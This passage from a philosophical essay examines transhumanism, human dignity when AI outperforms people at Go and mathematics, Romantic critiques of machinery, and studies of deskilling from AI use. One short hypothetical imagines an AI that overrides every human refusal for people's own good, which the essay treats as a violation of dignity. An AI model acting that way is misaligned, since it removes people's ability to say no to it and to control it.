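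Statements by advocates of enhancement provide some evidence for this second argument. Sandel quotes the biologist James Watson, who said he would call real stupidity a disease and wanted to "get rid of that, to help the lower 10 percent". Another biologist, Robert Sinsheimer, wrote about rescuing the losers of the genetic lottery, and he included fifty million "normal" Americans with an IQ below 90. Both men presented this as a kindness, but many of these people had presumably not thought of themselves as diseased or as losers.

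A transhumanist can reply that wanting to improve someone's condition does not imply contempt for the person. We teach children to read without thinking that illiterate people matter less, and doctors treat blindness without despising the blind. We also don't withhold vaccines to give nurses more opportunities for compassion. Posthumans would presumably still face grief, disagreement and accidents, so they would have limits too. I think this reply answers the argument about compassion fairly well, since suffering also makes many people bitter. It answers the argument about worth less well, because Watson's remark shows how easily a wish to help people can turn into a judgment about them. Transhumanists should guard against this in how they speak and which treatments they pay for.

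A secular humanist could share Leo's worry about unequal worth without sharing his religion. Catholic teaching holds that people have dignity because God made them in his image, which cannot persuade someone who does not believe in God. But sick and disabled people can have equal standing without that premise, because their lives matter to them and laws can protect them whatever anyone believes about creation. A secular humanist would judge each human limit by how it affects the people who live with it, and might keep some and abolish others. Leo also wants people to become more than they are, but he places the authentic "more than human" in grace, which in Christian theology is God's free gift. He therefore disagrees with transhumanists partly about whether people can achieve such a transformation by their own power.

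### Who counted as human?

Some thinkers called posthumanists also reject transhumanism. Critical posthumanists, who work mainly in philosophy and cultural theory, doubt that "the human" was ever a fixed thing that technology could damage or improve. They are not trying to build beings with greater capacities.

In "A Manifesto for Cyborgs" (1985), the American theorist Donna Haraway argued that the boundaries between human and animal, and between organism and machine, had already broken down. She used the cyborg, a hybrid of machine and organism, as an image for people who don't fit a single pure identity. She later disowned the label "posthumanist". Rosi Braidotti, in *The Posthuman* (2013), argues that the supposedly universal human being of European philosophy was in practice white, male and able-bodied, and that many people have never fully counted as human. Kant, for example, attributed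 dignity to every rational being, but he denied women the status of active citizens and wrote contemptuously about non-white people.

These critics object to transhumanism because it keeps the old humanist ideal and makes it more powerful. The posthuman of transhumanist writing is often a more rational and independent individual with better control over his body. Stefan Herbrechter, a German theorist who helped to define critical posthumanism, wants to question that ideal instead of using machines to complete it. Braidotti stresses how much people depend on one another, on other animals and on the Earth, which gives her a further reason to distrust the ideal of a self-sufficient individual.

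The history that critical posthumanists recount is a serious problem for anyone who defends "human nature" as if everyone had always agreed on what it was, but it doesn't show that we should give up the idea of human dignity. Abolitionists who depicted a kneeling slave asking "Am I not a man and a brother?" were appealing to that idea against people who applied it selectively. A critical posthumanist can say that we should therefore keep extending dignity to more beings, perhaps beyond our species. But we would still need some account of what qualifies a being for dignity, and showing that old boundaries were unjust does not supply one.

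### Which arguments apply to AI?

Kass, Fukuyama, Habermas and Sandel were writing mainly about biotechnology, but AI can change people's lives without changing their bodies. According to McAuley's *Public ideas*, Fukuyama said in an interview that the power to manipulate living things may matter more than AI in the long run. Walker's *Francis Fukuyama — AGI and the Recommencement of History* records him explaining in the same interview that heritable gene editing affects all of a person's descendants. AI does not directly alter the next generation in this way.

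Much of Kass's case against cloning does not apply to AI, because it concerns sex, birth and kinship. But he also found it grotesque to conceive a child to replace someone who had died, and people can now use chatbots to imitate a dead relative. The chatbot case lacks the main victim, a child who has to grow up as a copy. There may still be something wrong with offering a program as a substitute for a person, since on Kant's account nothing can replace a person. But a widow who uses the chatbot to remember her husband is not treating it as a substitute for him.

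AI challenges Factor X in a different way. AI systems use language and solve hard problems, which would undermine human standing if it depended on our being the only creatures with reason and language. If it depends on our having these capacities, AI doesn't threaten it, because we still have them when a machine acquires them too. Bostrom already wanted moral recognition to cover everyone who needs it, "flesh or silicon". Kant's argument would also extend that recognition to an AI that can really act for moral reasons, and a company could then no longer treat it as a product with a price.

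Habermas's argument applies more directly. An AI tutor might talk to a child every day and encourage the ambitions its designers prefer. The child can argue with the tutor, which she can't do with her genes, and her parents can switch it off. But the people who chose its aims never take part in the conversation. Habermas describes the genetic programmer in much the same way, as a co-player who never turns up as an opponent. The child would be better off if the company had to tell her parents what it had trained the tutor to encourage, and if other adults were around to disagree with the tutor.

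Habermas's argument is also awkward for AI alignment. Developers give an AI its goals before it can object. If the AI were a person, this would resemble the design he condemns, on a much larger scale. A developer could reply that parents can leave a child's natural inheritance alone, but an AI has none, so somebody has to shape it. That seems right, but it would not justify training an AI to be incapable of disagreeing if that AI were a person.

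Sandel would see the drive to mastery in the hope that superintelligence will abolish disease and arrange the economy. His point about solidarity, however, applies differently to AI. If machines did nearly all the work, hardly anyone could say that their own talent had earned the proceeds, so the case for sharing them would be stronger, though the owners of the machines might disagree.

In the comfortable world described earlier, the AI has not altered anybody's body, but Kass would probably still see the inhabitants as contented cows. By Kant's standard, they keep their dignity as long as they can act for moral reasons, though the AI could still violate that dignity. Habermas suggests a way to tell whether it does, since for him respecting people means leaving them able to answer yes or no. If the AI overrode every refusal for people's own good, it would be treating them as a designer treats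 an embryo, however pleasant their lives were.

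## Do humans lose their standing when machines outperform them?

Bioconservatives worry about what altering human nature would do to people. AI can take away people's rank as the most capable beings on Earth without altering them. Humans have lost flattering positions before, and the usual list of those losses comes from Sigmund Freud.

### Three blows and a fourth

In "A Difficulty in the Path of Psycho-Analysis" (1917), Freud counted three blows that science had dealt to human self-love. Copernicus showed that the Earth is not at the centre of the universe, and Darwin showed that people descend from other animals. Freud credited psychoanalysis with the third, the discovery that much of mental life is unconscious, so that the ego "is not master in its own house". In *The Fourth Revolution* (2014), the Italian philosopher Luciano Floridi added a fourth blow, which he traced to the British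 mathematician Alan Turing. Computers, he argued, have ended the human monopoly on reasoning and handling information.

In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), Turing answered a series of objections to the idea that machines could think, including one he called "Heads in the Sand". The objection is that thinking machines would be too dreadful, so we should hope they are impossible. Turing suspected that this feeling was strongest among intellectuals, because they value thinking more than other people do and tend to base their belief in human superiority on it. He didn't think the objection was worth refuting and wrote that consolation would be more appropriate, perhaps in the transmigration of souls.

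He was right that dread is no evidence against thinking machines, but if they are possible, their consequences could still be dreadful. The earlier blows from Copernicus and Darwin mostly hurt people's pride. A doctor who accepted Darwin's theory was as useful to her patients as before, but a machine that reasons better than she does may change how much they need her.

### Ashamed of being born

Günther Anders thought people had once been proud of the things they made but already felt inferior to them. In *The Obsolescence of Man* (1956), he describes visiting a technical exhibition in California with a friend. When the machines started up, the friend lowered his eyes and hid his hands behind his back, as if such clumsy old tools did not belong among them. Anders called this feeling Promethean shame, after the Titan who stole fire for mankind.

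According to Anders, Promethean shame is shame at having been born instead of made. Engineers specify a machine, improve it and replace its worn parts, but nobody specified the human body, and it can't be exchanged for a newer model. An essay on Anders published by Bard College quotes him as saying that people look like a "defective design" when devices are the standard. Kant thought dignity belongs to what can't be replaced, but someone who feels Promethean shame envies a light bulb because an identical one can take its place.

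Anders thought this shame led people to try to re-engineer themselves. If so, some transhumanists want enhancement out of embarrassment rather than for the new goods Bostrom describes. But a bad motive doesn't make a treatment bad. A man who takes a dementia drug because he is ashamed of forgetting names still benefits if it works.

The idea that people feel ashamed when machines outperform them also seems too general, since hardly anyone feels ashamed next to a crane or a pocket calculator. Being outperformed probably hurts most when people base their self-respect on the ability in question, as Turing suspected was true of intellectuals.

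### Does respect depend on coming first?

Some argue that if machines surpass people, people could lose moral standing as well as pride. People often justify their treatment of other animals by pointing to human intelligence. If greater intelligence earns greater respect, a more intelligent AI deserves more respect than we do, and it could use our own reasoning to justify treating us as we treat pigs.

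The usual reply is that moral standing never depended on being the most intelligent. Newborn babies and disabled people, whose cases made Fukuyama's Factor X hard to defend, have the same moral standing as any professor. If a person's rank in intelligence doesn't affect their moral standing, it is hard to see why a machine that outranks everyone should affect it.

This reply works, but anyone who uses it can no longer rely on intelligence to explain why pigs count for less. One alternative is to say that babies matter because they can suffer and their lives can go well or badly for them, but this is also true of pigs. Another is to say that intelligence matters only up to a threshold that most humans pass, but this leaves out babies, and a superintelligence could set a higher threshold that no human would pass.

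People may ignore even a sound argument about moral standing. In the twentieth century, American states sterilised more than 60,000 people, many of whom officials had labelled "feeble-minded". The Nazis murdered disabled people after describing them as "useless eaters". The victims had the same moral standing as everyone else, but the people in power judged them by their supposed usefulness.

People don't always lose their standing when they are no longer needed. Employers no longer need most retired people, and rich countries treat them fairly well. But retired people vote, they own property, their children love them, and most workers expect to be old one day. If machines made nearly everyone unnecessary, losing protections like these would be more dangerous than losing rank. Fields where machines already lead are therefore a limited guide, because the people who work in them still have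 votes and savings.

### Go after AlphaGo

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Lee retired in 2019, at 36. He told the Yonhap news agency that even if he became the best player in the world, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". He had also quarrelled with the Korean professional association, so AI may not have been his only reason. But the loss he described was purely one of rank, since the rules of Go had not changed and he could still beat nearly every human opponent.

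Professional Go players who carried on after machines surpassed them got better. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to compare the player's chance of winning after each move with the chance after the move the program would have chosen. The quality of human moves rose significantly after superhuman programs appeared. Players also tried more moves that nobody had played before, and these became more strongly associated with good play.

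The study has no comparison group of professionals who never saw the programs, so other changes in training could explain part of the improvement. It also uses a program to measure how well people play, which favours anyone who copies a program, though copying a program that beats everybody probably does make a player better. The study doesn't show whether the players enjoyed the game as much as before.

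Professional Go survived because its fans want to watch people compete, and organisers can ban computer help. Few spectators care that a program would have found a better move, just as few people at a marathon care that a car is faster. Work that people value for its product is not protected in this way.

### Mathematicians lose first place

In mathematics, people admire the mathematician as well as the theorem, but once somebody proves a conjecture, nobody else can be the first to prove it.

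In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which carries a million-dollar prize. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The proof shows that a flow that starts out smooth can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force acts on it. The case without such a force is still open. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, writes in his blog post *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026) that people and AI both made crucial contributions and that the credit is disputed.

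On 6 October the company released 372 more results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns systems of simple equations in which some choice of values would satisfy 99% of the equations. The conjecture is that no fast method can find values that satisfy even 1% of them, provided that the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check have no fast method either. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge announced that Anthropic's models had proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis. The original hypothesis, from 1859, limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from a simple estimate. Aaronson (2026) notes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof takes up 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

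The machines' lead is not complete. OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems to get its 372 results, though it spent only about three hours on each. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), doubts that P versus NP, a central question about the limits of computation, will be settled in his lifetime "by man or machine".

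Even so, many mathematicians reacted as if they had lost something for good. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) quotes Aaronson as saying that human mathematicians are "forevermore dethroned". Two days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Ken Ono, who had left academia for an AI company, warned about 150 people at Berkeley that they might be entering a profession that no longer exists. They interrupted him so often that he couldn't get through a single slide. Xena's *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026), by a mathematician who is excited about AI, sorts colleagues' reactions by the stages of grief. A doctoral student wondered what the point of it all was after ChatGPT solved, at the first attempt, a step of a proof on which the student had been stuck. Peter Scholze, a winner of the Fields Medal, says he will not use AI at all.

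This sounds more like bereavement than Promethean shame. The people quoted here miss being needed, or fear they soon won't be, and none of them wishes to have been manufactured.

The experience of Dana Moshkovitz, who is married to Aaronson, shows that people can keep their colleagues' respect after a machine outperforms them. She had worked towards a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture since about 2009. When OpenAI's proof appeared, their nine-year-old son taunted her that she had "got cooked". She complained that the paper was unreadable without AI help and used a bizarre construction unlike anything in the field. But she studied it for weeks with colleagues and an AI model, and by the end of October, Aaronson (2026) writes in *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz*, she probably understood it as well as anyone. Her colleagues still needed her knowledge, now to understand the proof, and other researchers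 came to hear her explain it.

### Theorems or understanding?

Many mathematicians now say that their subject was always about understanding. Scholze gives an example from the study of elliptic curves. When two people found a record-breaking curve, they also had a geometric explanation of where it came from. The newer records came with only equations, and he says we didn't really learn anything from them.

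Zibrowius (2026), in *Disgusted by AI?*, calls talk of shared understanding a "feel-good fairy-tale". He thinks mathematicians have always cared most about being first, and AI companies have only taken this culture to its extreme. But some mathematicians valued understanding long before AI threatened them. Bessis (2026) opens *The fall of the theorem economy*, which appeared before the summer's results, with a remark by the late Bill Thurston that mathematics produces clarity and understanding, "not theorems, by themselves".

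Bessis also provides evidence for Zibrowius's side. He once announced a theorem at the bottom of a slide and never wrote out the proof, hoping that a younger mathematician would. He now thinks that claiming the result left no one else an incentive to write the proof, because he had already taken the credit. Mathematicians can sincerely value understanding and still reward being first, much as a university can value teaching but promote people for their research.

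If understanding is only another contest with machines, it protects people's standing for a while at best. Fortnow's co-blogger Bill Gasarch says that Fortnow asked Claude for a better write-up of the Unique Games proof and got one. In another post on Computational Complexity, the two discuss why anyone should still read proofs. Fortnow points out that AI can already adapt an old proof to a new theorem and may soon suggest projects for students. Gasarch's remaining reason is personal enlightenment, which he compares to reading a history of American-Russian relations. That reason doesn't depend on outperforming machines, because a machine that understands a proof better than you do still can't understand it for you. But taxpayers may be less willing to fund reading proofs for personal enlightenment.

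In *AI and Mathematics* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the Oxford mathematician András Juhász admits that he fears for his job. He still wants to protect the human ability to understand and explore mathematics, but not by keeping problems unsolved to preserve a familiar way of working. This seems right. Patients would rightly object if doctors suppressed a cure to go on looking for it, and the public has a similar claim on mathematics, although the benefits are usually less direct.

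### How to judge people when machines find the proofs

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has introduced rules to uphold the ideal that researchers understand their work. Its *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI makes it much easier to solve important open problems without understanding them. The organisers feared a flood of papers and talks by authors who couldn't answer basic questions, so for the 2027 conference they limit each author to five submissions, publish every submission under its authors' names, and ask everyone to disclose how they used AI. They also require all listed authors to be human.

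Each paper also needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one author appears and explains the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow authors to use AI to help with the slides but not to give the talk, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. Even with the limits, the conference received 1,665 papers, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years. It's too early to know whether the videos work. A good speaker could rehearse an explanation of a proof she only half understands, and shyness might keep an author from clearly explaining a proof she knows well.

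Fortnow discusses the same difficulty for careers in "How Will We Judge?", a post of 19 November 2026. Universities have to decide whom to admit, hire and promote, but a long list of papers may now reflect skill at prompting or money for the best models. If committees rely on authors' statements about their AI use, authors will word them to their advantage. Recommendation letters no longer help much, because AI seems to write many of them. Fortnow recommends guidelines by a group of theory faculty. Committees would consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, along with any number of earlier ones, and would test more thoroughly how well the candidate understands them, for example in a talk at the blackboard.

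He also suggests an AI interviewer could check a candidate's understanding, though he suspects departments would feel queasy about it. Their unease would be understandable, because the machine that had outperformed the candidates would also decide which of them deserved a job.

So far, mathematicians have lost status faster than they have lost jobs. In his yearly academic job market forecast, Fortnow expects the strongest theory students to find good positions and the next tier to struggle. He blames university finances, visa policy and falling enrolment in computer science as well as AI. He also sees quite a few departments hiring, some for new AI courses. This is weak evidence about what happens to people who are no longer needed, because universities still need these people to teach and only months have passed.

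### Is AI superhuman?

The philosopher Shannon Vallor thinks that people concede too much to machines before any machine has overtaken them. In 2023 she asked the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio why he called AI "superhuman" when it had no consciousness, empathy or moral intelligence. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Vallor (2024) argues that a machine can be superhuman in speed or accuracy without being more than human. To call it superhuman without qualification, we first have to reduce people to a set of tasks, usually paid ones. That comparison leaves out the parent who comforts a child and the citizen who decides what is fair.

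Part of her case is out of date. She described AI as merely a faster problem-solver, but the results of 2026 involve more than speed. Gasarch's example is the problem of colouring the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. People had shown that this takes at least five colours by finding a large, awkward network of points. OpenAI's model showed that five are not enough, and it did so with an entirely different approach, using an old idea about simpler colourings in a new way to prove something about all colourings. When Gasarch first heard of the result, he assumed that the model had searched for a bigger network.

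Vallor's distinction between doing a task better and being more than human still holds. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis wouldn't show whether the system that found it feels anything or would be a good friend. We could accurately call that system "superhuman at mathematics", but this compares it with humans only in mathematics. Vallor's distinction is also consistent with her view that AI is dangerous, because a system doesn't need empathy to break into a computer network.

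Changing the word would improve people's treatment less than she hopes. An employer who wants a task done will use a machine if it does the task better, whatever he calls it. Mathematicians had also begun to take a narrower view of themselves before AI arrived, if Zibrowius is right that they honoured the first proof far more than the best explanation.

Vallor gives empathy and moral intelligence as examples of what AI lacks. But if people deserve respect because they have these qualities and machines don't, their standing seems to depend on machines never acquiring them. It would be safer to say that people matter because their lives can go well or badly for them, which would remain true even if a machine turned out to be kinder than we are.

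## What did the Romantics fear from machines, and does the evidence bear them out?

A machine can harm people without outranking them, by taking over things they used to do so that they get worse at doing them. The Romantics based a criticism of modern life on this possibility. They believed that human powers such as judgment, imagination and sympathy grow with use and weaken without it. A machine removes some occasions for using them, and a society organised like a machine removes many more, because it gives each person one small function and rewards little else. Society becomes richer and more capable, but its members become less capable.

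This is a claim about causes, and researchers have begun to test parts of it on people who use AI.

### The axe and the wrist

The Genevan philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in *Discourse on the Sciences and the Arts* (1750), gave the Romantics many of their themes a generation before the movement began. He argued that learning had corrupted morals. The sciences and arts, he wrote, "spread garlands of flowers over the iron chains" that weigh people down, and so teach them to love their servitude. He also thought that politeness makes everyone behave alike, so people learn who their friends are only in an emergency, when it is too late. His evidence was that Egypt, Athens, Rome and Constantinople all became learned and then fell to conquerors. But conquerors also overran many peoples who had no philosophers, and Sparta, his model of virtuous ignorance, lived off the labour of serfs.

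Rousseau's second *Discourse*, on the origin of inequality, has a better argument. He imagines a man in the state of nature whose only instrument is his body. If this man had owned an axe, he would never have learned to break thick branches with his hands, and if he had owned a ladder, he would not climb trees so nimbly. A civilised man with time to collect his machines would easily beat him, but would lose if both fought naked and unarmed. Rousseau thought horses and bulls likewise lose half their strength and courage when people domesticate them. He acknowledged that this history was hypothetical.

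The civilised man could answer that he has an axe, so he doesn't need a stronger wrist. One reply is that the axe may break, or belong to somebody who can take it away. Another is that climbing a tree may be worth doing even when a ladder is available. Unlike the first reply, this one would hold even if the tool never failed.

### Divided people

The German poet Friedrich Schiller applied this reasoning to society in *Letters on the Aesthetic Education of Man* (1795). In the sixth letter he compares his contemporaries with the ancient Greeks, among whom, he believed, a single citizen could represent the whole of humanity. In modern Europe, he argued, each person develops one human power and leaves the others stunted, so you would have to look at many people to find them all. Schiller blamed the growth of knowledge, which had separated the sciences, and the complicated machinery of the state,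 which had separated ranks and occupations. He thought that a man who hears only "the monotonous sound of the perpetually revolving wheel" becomes a copy of his trade.

Schiller thought this happened because the state values citizens only for their function. People neglect abilities that bring neither honour nor profit, and most have little energy left after work to develop them. Their feelings suffer too. The abstract thinker often has a cold heart because he takes every impression apart, and the man of business has a narrow one because he can't imagine any way of life except his own.

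He conceded that this division was "the only open road for the progress of the race". Nobody would have invented the calculus without years of one-sided concentration. But he denied that progress could justify sacrificing the people who made it, because whole generations would then have worked as slaves so that later ones could be healthy and complete. He insisted that the sacrifice must be avoidable and put his hope in art, but he didn't show that it could be avoided.

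People who were not Romantics also noticed the damage. Adam Smith admired the division of labour in a pin factory, but warned in 1776 that a man who spends his life on a few simple operations generally becomes "as stupid and ignorant as it is possible for a human creature to become". The English critic John Ruskin also used the example of pin-making in "The Nature of Gothic" (1853), a chapter of his book on Venice. "It is not, truly speaking, the labour that is divided; but the men", he wrote. He described workers who sat all day chopping glass rods into beads, their hands constantly trembling, and told young ladies who bought the beads that they were taking part in the slave trade.

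Ruskin preferred the rough carving on medieval cathedrals because its irregularities showed that the masons had been free to invent and make mistakes. He advised customers not to buy anything unnecessary if its makers had no share in inventing it, and not to demand a perfect finish for its own sake. (Karl Marx, writing in the same years, blamed workshop owners instead of customers.) Some work with AI may fail Ruskin's standard. An illustrator who used to invent pictures may now spend the day correcting the hands in pictures that a model produced. She still has a job, but the machine has taken over the inventing, which Ruskin thought made the work fit for a human being.

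### Mechanical in head and in heart

The Scottish essayist Thomas Carlyle thought the larger danger was that people would start to think like machines even when no machine was present. In *Signs of the Times* (1829), he called his own time the Age of Machinery. He acknowledged that machines had left people much better fed, clothed and housed, but he thought people had become "mechanical in head and in heart, as well as in hand". He complained that schools taught by standard systems that any teacher could operate, and that anyone with a truth to tell first had to form a committee, issue a prospectus and hold a public dinner. He described even higher mathematics as an "arithmetical mill" that produced the right answer as long as somebody turned the handle.

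Carlyle contrasted "Mechanics", which covers institutions, incentives and calculations of profit, with "Dynamics", the inner forces of love, fear, wonder, poetry and religion. He claimed that every great human achievement came from Dynamics. One of his examples is the Crusades, but it is a weak one because they also needed ships and money. He admitted that cultivating the inner forces too much leads to superstition and fanaticism, and he wanted people to develop both Mechanics and Dynamics. His plausible point is that reformers who think only about incentives may stop asking whether anyone cares about the work. For example, a hospital could meet all its targets even if its nurses had stopped caring about their patients.

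Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) is the most famous Romantic story about technology. Most of the harm in it follows from what Victor Frankenstein does after he creates life, though people usually read it as a warning against creating life at all. He runs away on the night his creature wakes, and never names or raises it. The creature learns to speak by secretly watching a family through a crack in a wall. It saves a girl from drowning, and her companion shoots it. "Misery made me a fiend", it tells Victor. When it murders his young brother and a court condemns an innocent servant for the crime, Victor knows the truth but keeps it to himself.

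Victor also suffers the narrowing Schiller described. While he is building the creature, he stops writing to his family and no longer notices the seasons. He later decides that any study that weakens your affections is unfit for the human mind. The novel could support two lessons about AI. Developers may have to look after what they make and answer for it, or there may be things they should not make at all. Victor reaches the second conclusion when he destroys the companion he has promised the creature, because he fears what their descendants might do.

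### What did they want instead?

In his preface to *Lyrical Ballads* (1800), William Wordsworth complained that new forces were combining "to blunt the discriminating powers of the mind". He blamed crowded cities, monotonous jobs and a craving for extraordinary events, which the rapid spread of news satisfied every hour. He thought poetry about ordinary rural life could restore people's ability to feel strongly without such crude stimulants.

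Wordsworth and Samuel Taylor Coleridge regarded imagination as the power that joins thought to feeling, so that a person experiences a tree or a neighbour as a whole instead of as a set of facts. Nature mattered to them partly because nobody had designed it for a purpose, so paying attention to it exercised the mind in a way that work did not. Schiller thought play had a similar role, with reason and the senses acting together with nothing to gain, and he believed people are fully human only when they play.

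Complete wholeness is too much to ask, because if surgeons divided their time equally between surgery, poetry and politics, more of their patients would die. A more modest and defensible ideal is that nobody's daily life should use so few of their abilities that the rest waste away. Ruskin's bead makers could not meet this standard, though a surgeon with free evenings can.

### The case for letting machines do it

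The American lawyer Timothy Walker answered Carlyle in his 1831 essay "Defence of Mechanical Philosophy". *Perfect Slaves* (Cardoso, 2008) quotes its main argument. Walker argued that everyone has to spend some time keeping their body alive, which leaves less time for the mind, so "the more work we can compel inert matter to do for us", the better for our minds. If machines met every bodily need, he thought, nothing would stop all mankind from becoming philosophers, poets and lovers of art.

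Walker agreed with the Romantics about which powers matter most, but he blamed drudgery for stunting those powers. This is a serious objection, since a medieval peasant who ploughed from dawn to dusk had little time to cultivate his imagination. People in rich countries now work far fewer hours than factory hands did in Walker's time, and nearly all can read.

People haven't all used their leisure for philosophy, though. In surveys of how Americans spend their time, television takes up about half of their leisure and reading for pleasure a few per cent. MacLean, in *Not Letting AI Master Us*, raises the same doubt about the time that AI saves. The economist Tyler Cowen told readers that he was using the time he saved to read Anthony Trollope's novels, but he is hardly typical.

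Cardoso points to another weakness in Walker's argument. Walker dismissed the people whom machines had thrown out of work as a "temporary inconvenience". They had plenty of leisure, but leisure is of limited use without an income, and as far as anyone knows they produced little philosophy. Walker also assumed that machines would take over the drudgery and leave the higher activities to people, but which work machines take over depends on what they can do. In nineteenth-century paper mills, women still did some of the work because no machine could copy their skills, yet their employers called them unskilled and paid them accordingly. AI has so far made more progress with essays and proofs than with cleaning bathrooms.

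Walker still has followers. The Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence (2026) looks at how AI could relieve people of mental burdens and free them for more creative thinking. Cosmos Institute's *On the Noble Uses of AI* accepts that some abilities will waste away and argues that this loss can be worthwhile. Calculators weakened mental arithmetic, yet mathematicians became better at mathematics. But those mathematicians had learned arithmetic before they used calculators, which did only a small part of their work. The loss seems harder to justify if a tool can do all of the work and a child gets it before learning anything.

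### Were they only nostalgic?

In *The Two Cultures* (1959), the English novelist and scientist C. P. Snow called literary intellectuals natural Luddites, after the English workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. He pointed out that wherever the poor had the chance, they left the land for the factories as fast as the factories could take them. This would be hard to explain if village life had been as whole and satisfying as the Romantics supposed. Schiller's idealized view of the Greeks is even easier to criticize, because slaves did much of their work and Athenian women had no political rights.

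The charge of nostalgia fits some Romantics better than others. Carlyle wrote that life consists "not in turning back, not in resisting", and he expected Mechanism to change from a hard taskmaster into an obedient servant. Snow's evidence shows only that people preferred factory wages to rural poverty, which they could sensibly do even if the work dulled their minds.

A more philosophical objection is that saying technology corrupts us requires some idea of who we would be without it. Western Sydney University's *Where have all the Luddites gone?*, a review of Richard King's book *Here Be Monsters*, reports that King thinks criticism of technology went out of fashion because academics have distrusted any fixed idea of human nature for nearly half a century. King wants to bring the idea back. The simplest Romantic claim doesn't depend on it, however, because we can find out whether a doctor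 has lost a skill by comparing her with herself a few months earlier.

### What happens when the AI is switched off?

Psychologists use the term cognitive offloading for handing mental work to a notebook, a calculator or an AI. It may mean only that people put in less effort, or that they never acquire a skill, or that they lose one they already had. Charles Ess, who writes about ethics and digital media, calls losing a skill "deskilling" and never acquiring it "no-skilling". News reports often don't distinguish between the three.

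There is plenty of evidence that people make less effort when they use AI, but it doesn't prove much. Researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 319 office workers in 2025, and those who trusted AI more reported thinking less critically about their tasks. Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recorded the brain activity of 54 people writing essays. Those who used ChatGPT showed the weakest connections between brain regions, and most of them could not correctly quote from the essay they had just written. This shows that their brains were doing less work, as you would expect, but not that using ChatGPT had damaged them.

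When Benjamin Lira and colleagues asked people to practise writing cover letters, those who practised with AI made less effort but later wrote better letters without it, probably because they had learned from the good examples it gave them. The Romantics believed that abilities grow with use, but this experiment suggests that seeing skilled work can sometimes help as much as struggling alone.

The evidence on skills that people fail to acquire is stronger, because several experiments randomly assigned people to use AI or not. The best known took place in a Turkish high school in 2023, with nearly a thousand pupils. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues had teachers explain a mathematical topic, which the pupils then practised. Some classes used only their books and notes, some also had a chatbot that would solve any problem for them, and some had a version that gave hints instead of answers. Afterwards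 everyone took a test without AI. The table compares the two chatbot groups with the pupils who had no AI.

| Help during practice | Marks in practice | Marks in the test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that gives answers | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor that gives hints | 127% higher | about the same |

The pupils with the ordinary chatbot did not realise that they had learned less. Their chatbot ran on GPT-4 and made many mistakes that a current model would avoid. Better answers would remove one source of confusion but give pupils even less reason to work anything out. The tutor shows that the harm is avoidable, though its pupils did much better in practice without any lasting gain.

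Adults who already have related skills can run into the same problem. In a trial that Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin published in January 2026, 52 mostly junior programmers had to learn an unfamiliar software library. Half of them could use an AI assistant, and they finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that was not statistically significant. They then averaged 50% on a quiz about the library, compared with 67% for those who had worked without AI. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, which programmers still have to do when an AI writes their code. The study came from Anthropic, which sells AI for programming and had no commercial reason to want this result.

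How participants used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Those who let it write everything generally scored below 40%, while those who asked it to explain concepts scored 65% or more. But participants chose for themselves how to use it. More curious programmers may both ask for explanations and do better in quizzes, so the comparison doesn't prove that people who let the assistant write everything would learn as much if they asked for explanations instead.

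The main evidence that experts lose skills comes from four Polish clinics that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopies in late 2021. The tool marks possible adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reviewed the records of 19 experienced doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the tool arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the next three months, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without the tool. They were missing adenomas in about six more patients per hundred, with a margin of error from about two to ten.

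Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) review this study in *Is AI making us stupid?* and conclude that the tool may have led to a decay in skill. Caution is warranted because the clinics performed many more examinations in the second period, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired, and the patients may have differed. Even with the tool switched on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before the tool was introduced. The tool is supposed to raise that rate, so something else had probably changed as well.

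Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the tool to mark the screen, and so looked less carefully when it was off. A lapse of attention is just as dangerous for the patient, but it should be much easier to reverse than a loss of skill. Researchers could tell which it was by taking the tool away for a month and checking whether the doctors recover.

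Other experiments have found clear gains. At Harvard, Gregory Kestin and colleagues gave 194 physics students either a good interactive class or a lesson at home with a carefully designed AI tutor. The students learned about twice as much with the tutor, and in less time, though the test came immediately afterwards and didn't measure how much they would remember a year later. Professional Go players also improved after machines surpassed them.

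Cash and colleagues also ask whether AI could weaken the basic abilities that underlie particular skills, such as working memory and attention. They think this is less likely. Training people on memory puzzles makes them better at those puzzles and little else, so giving up one kind of practice may also do only limited damage. But they caution that nobody knows what years of offloading mental work to AI would do, especially to young children, and schooling does seem to change basic abilities modestly.

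The Romantics were right that people often fail to develop an ability if a machine exercises it for them. They were less right to treat this as a general law about machines, because a software tutor that withholds the answer can make students exercise the ability themselves. Schiller's larger claim, that the whole person is diminished, has little direct support so far, but the experiments last only hours or weeks and his claim was about lifetimes.

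### Imagination, friendship and judgment

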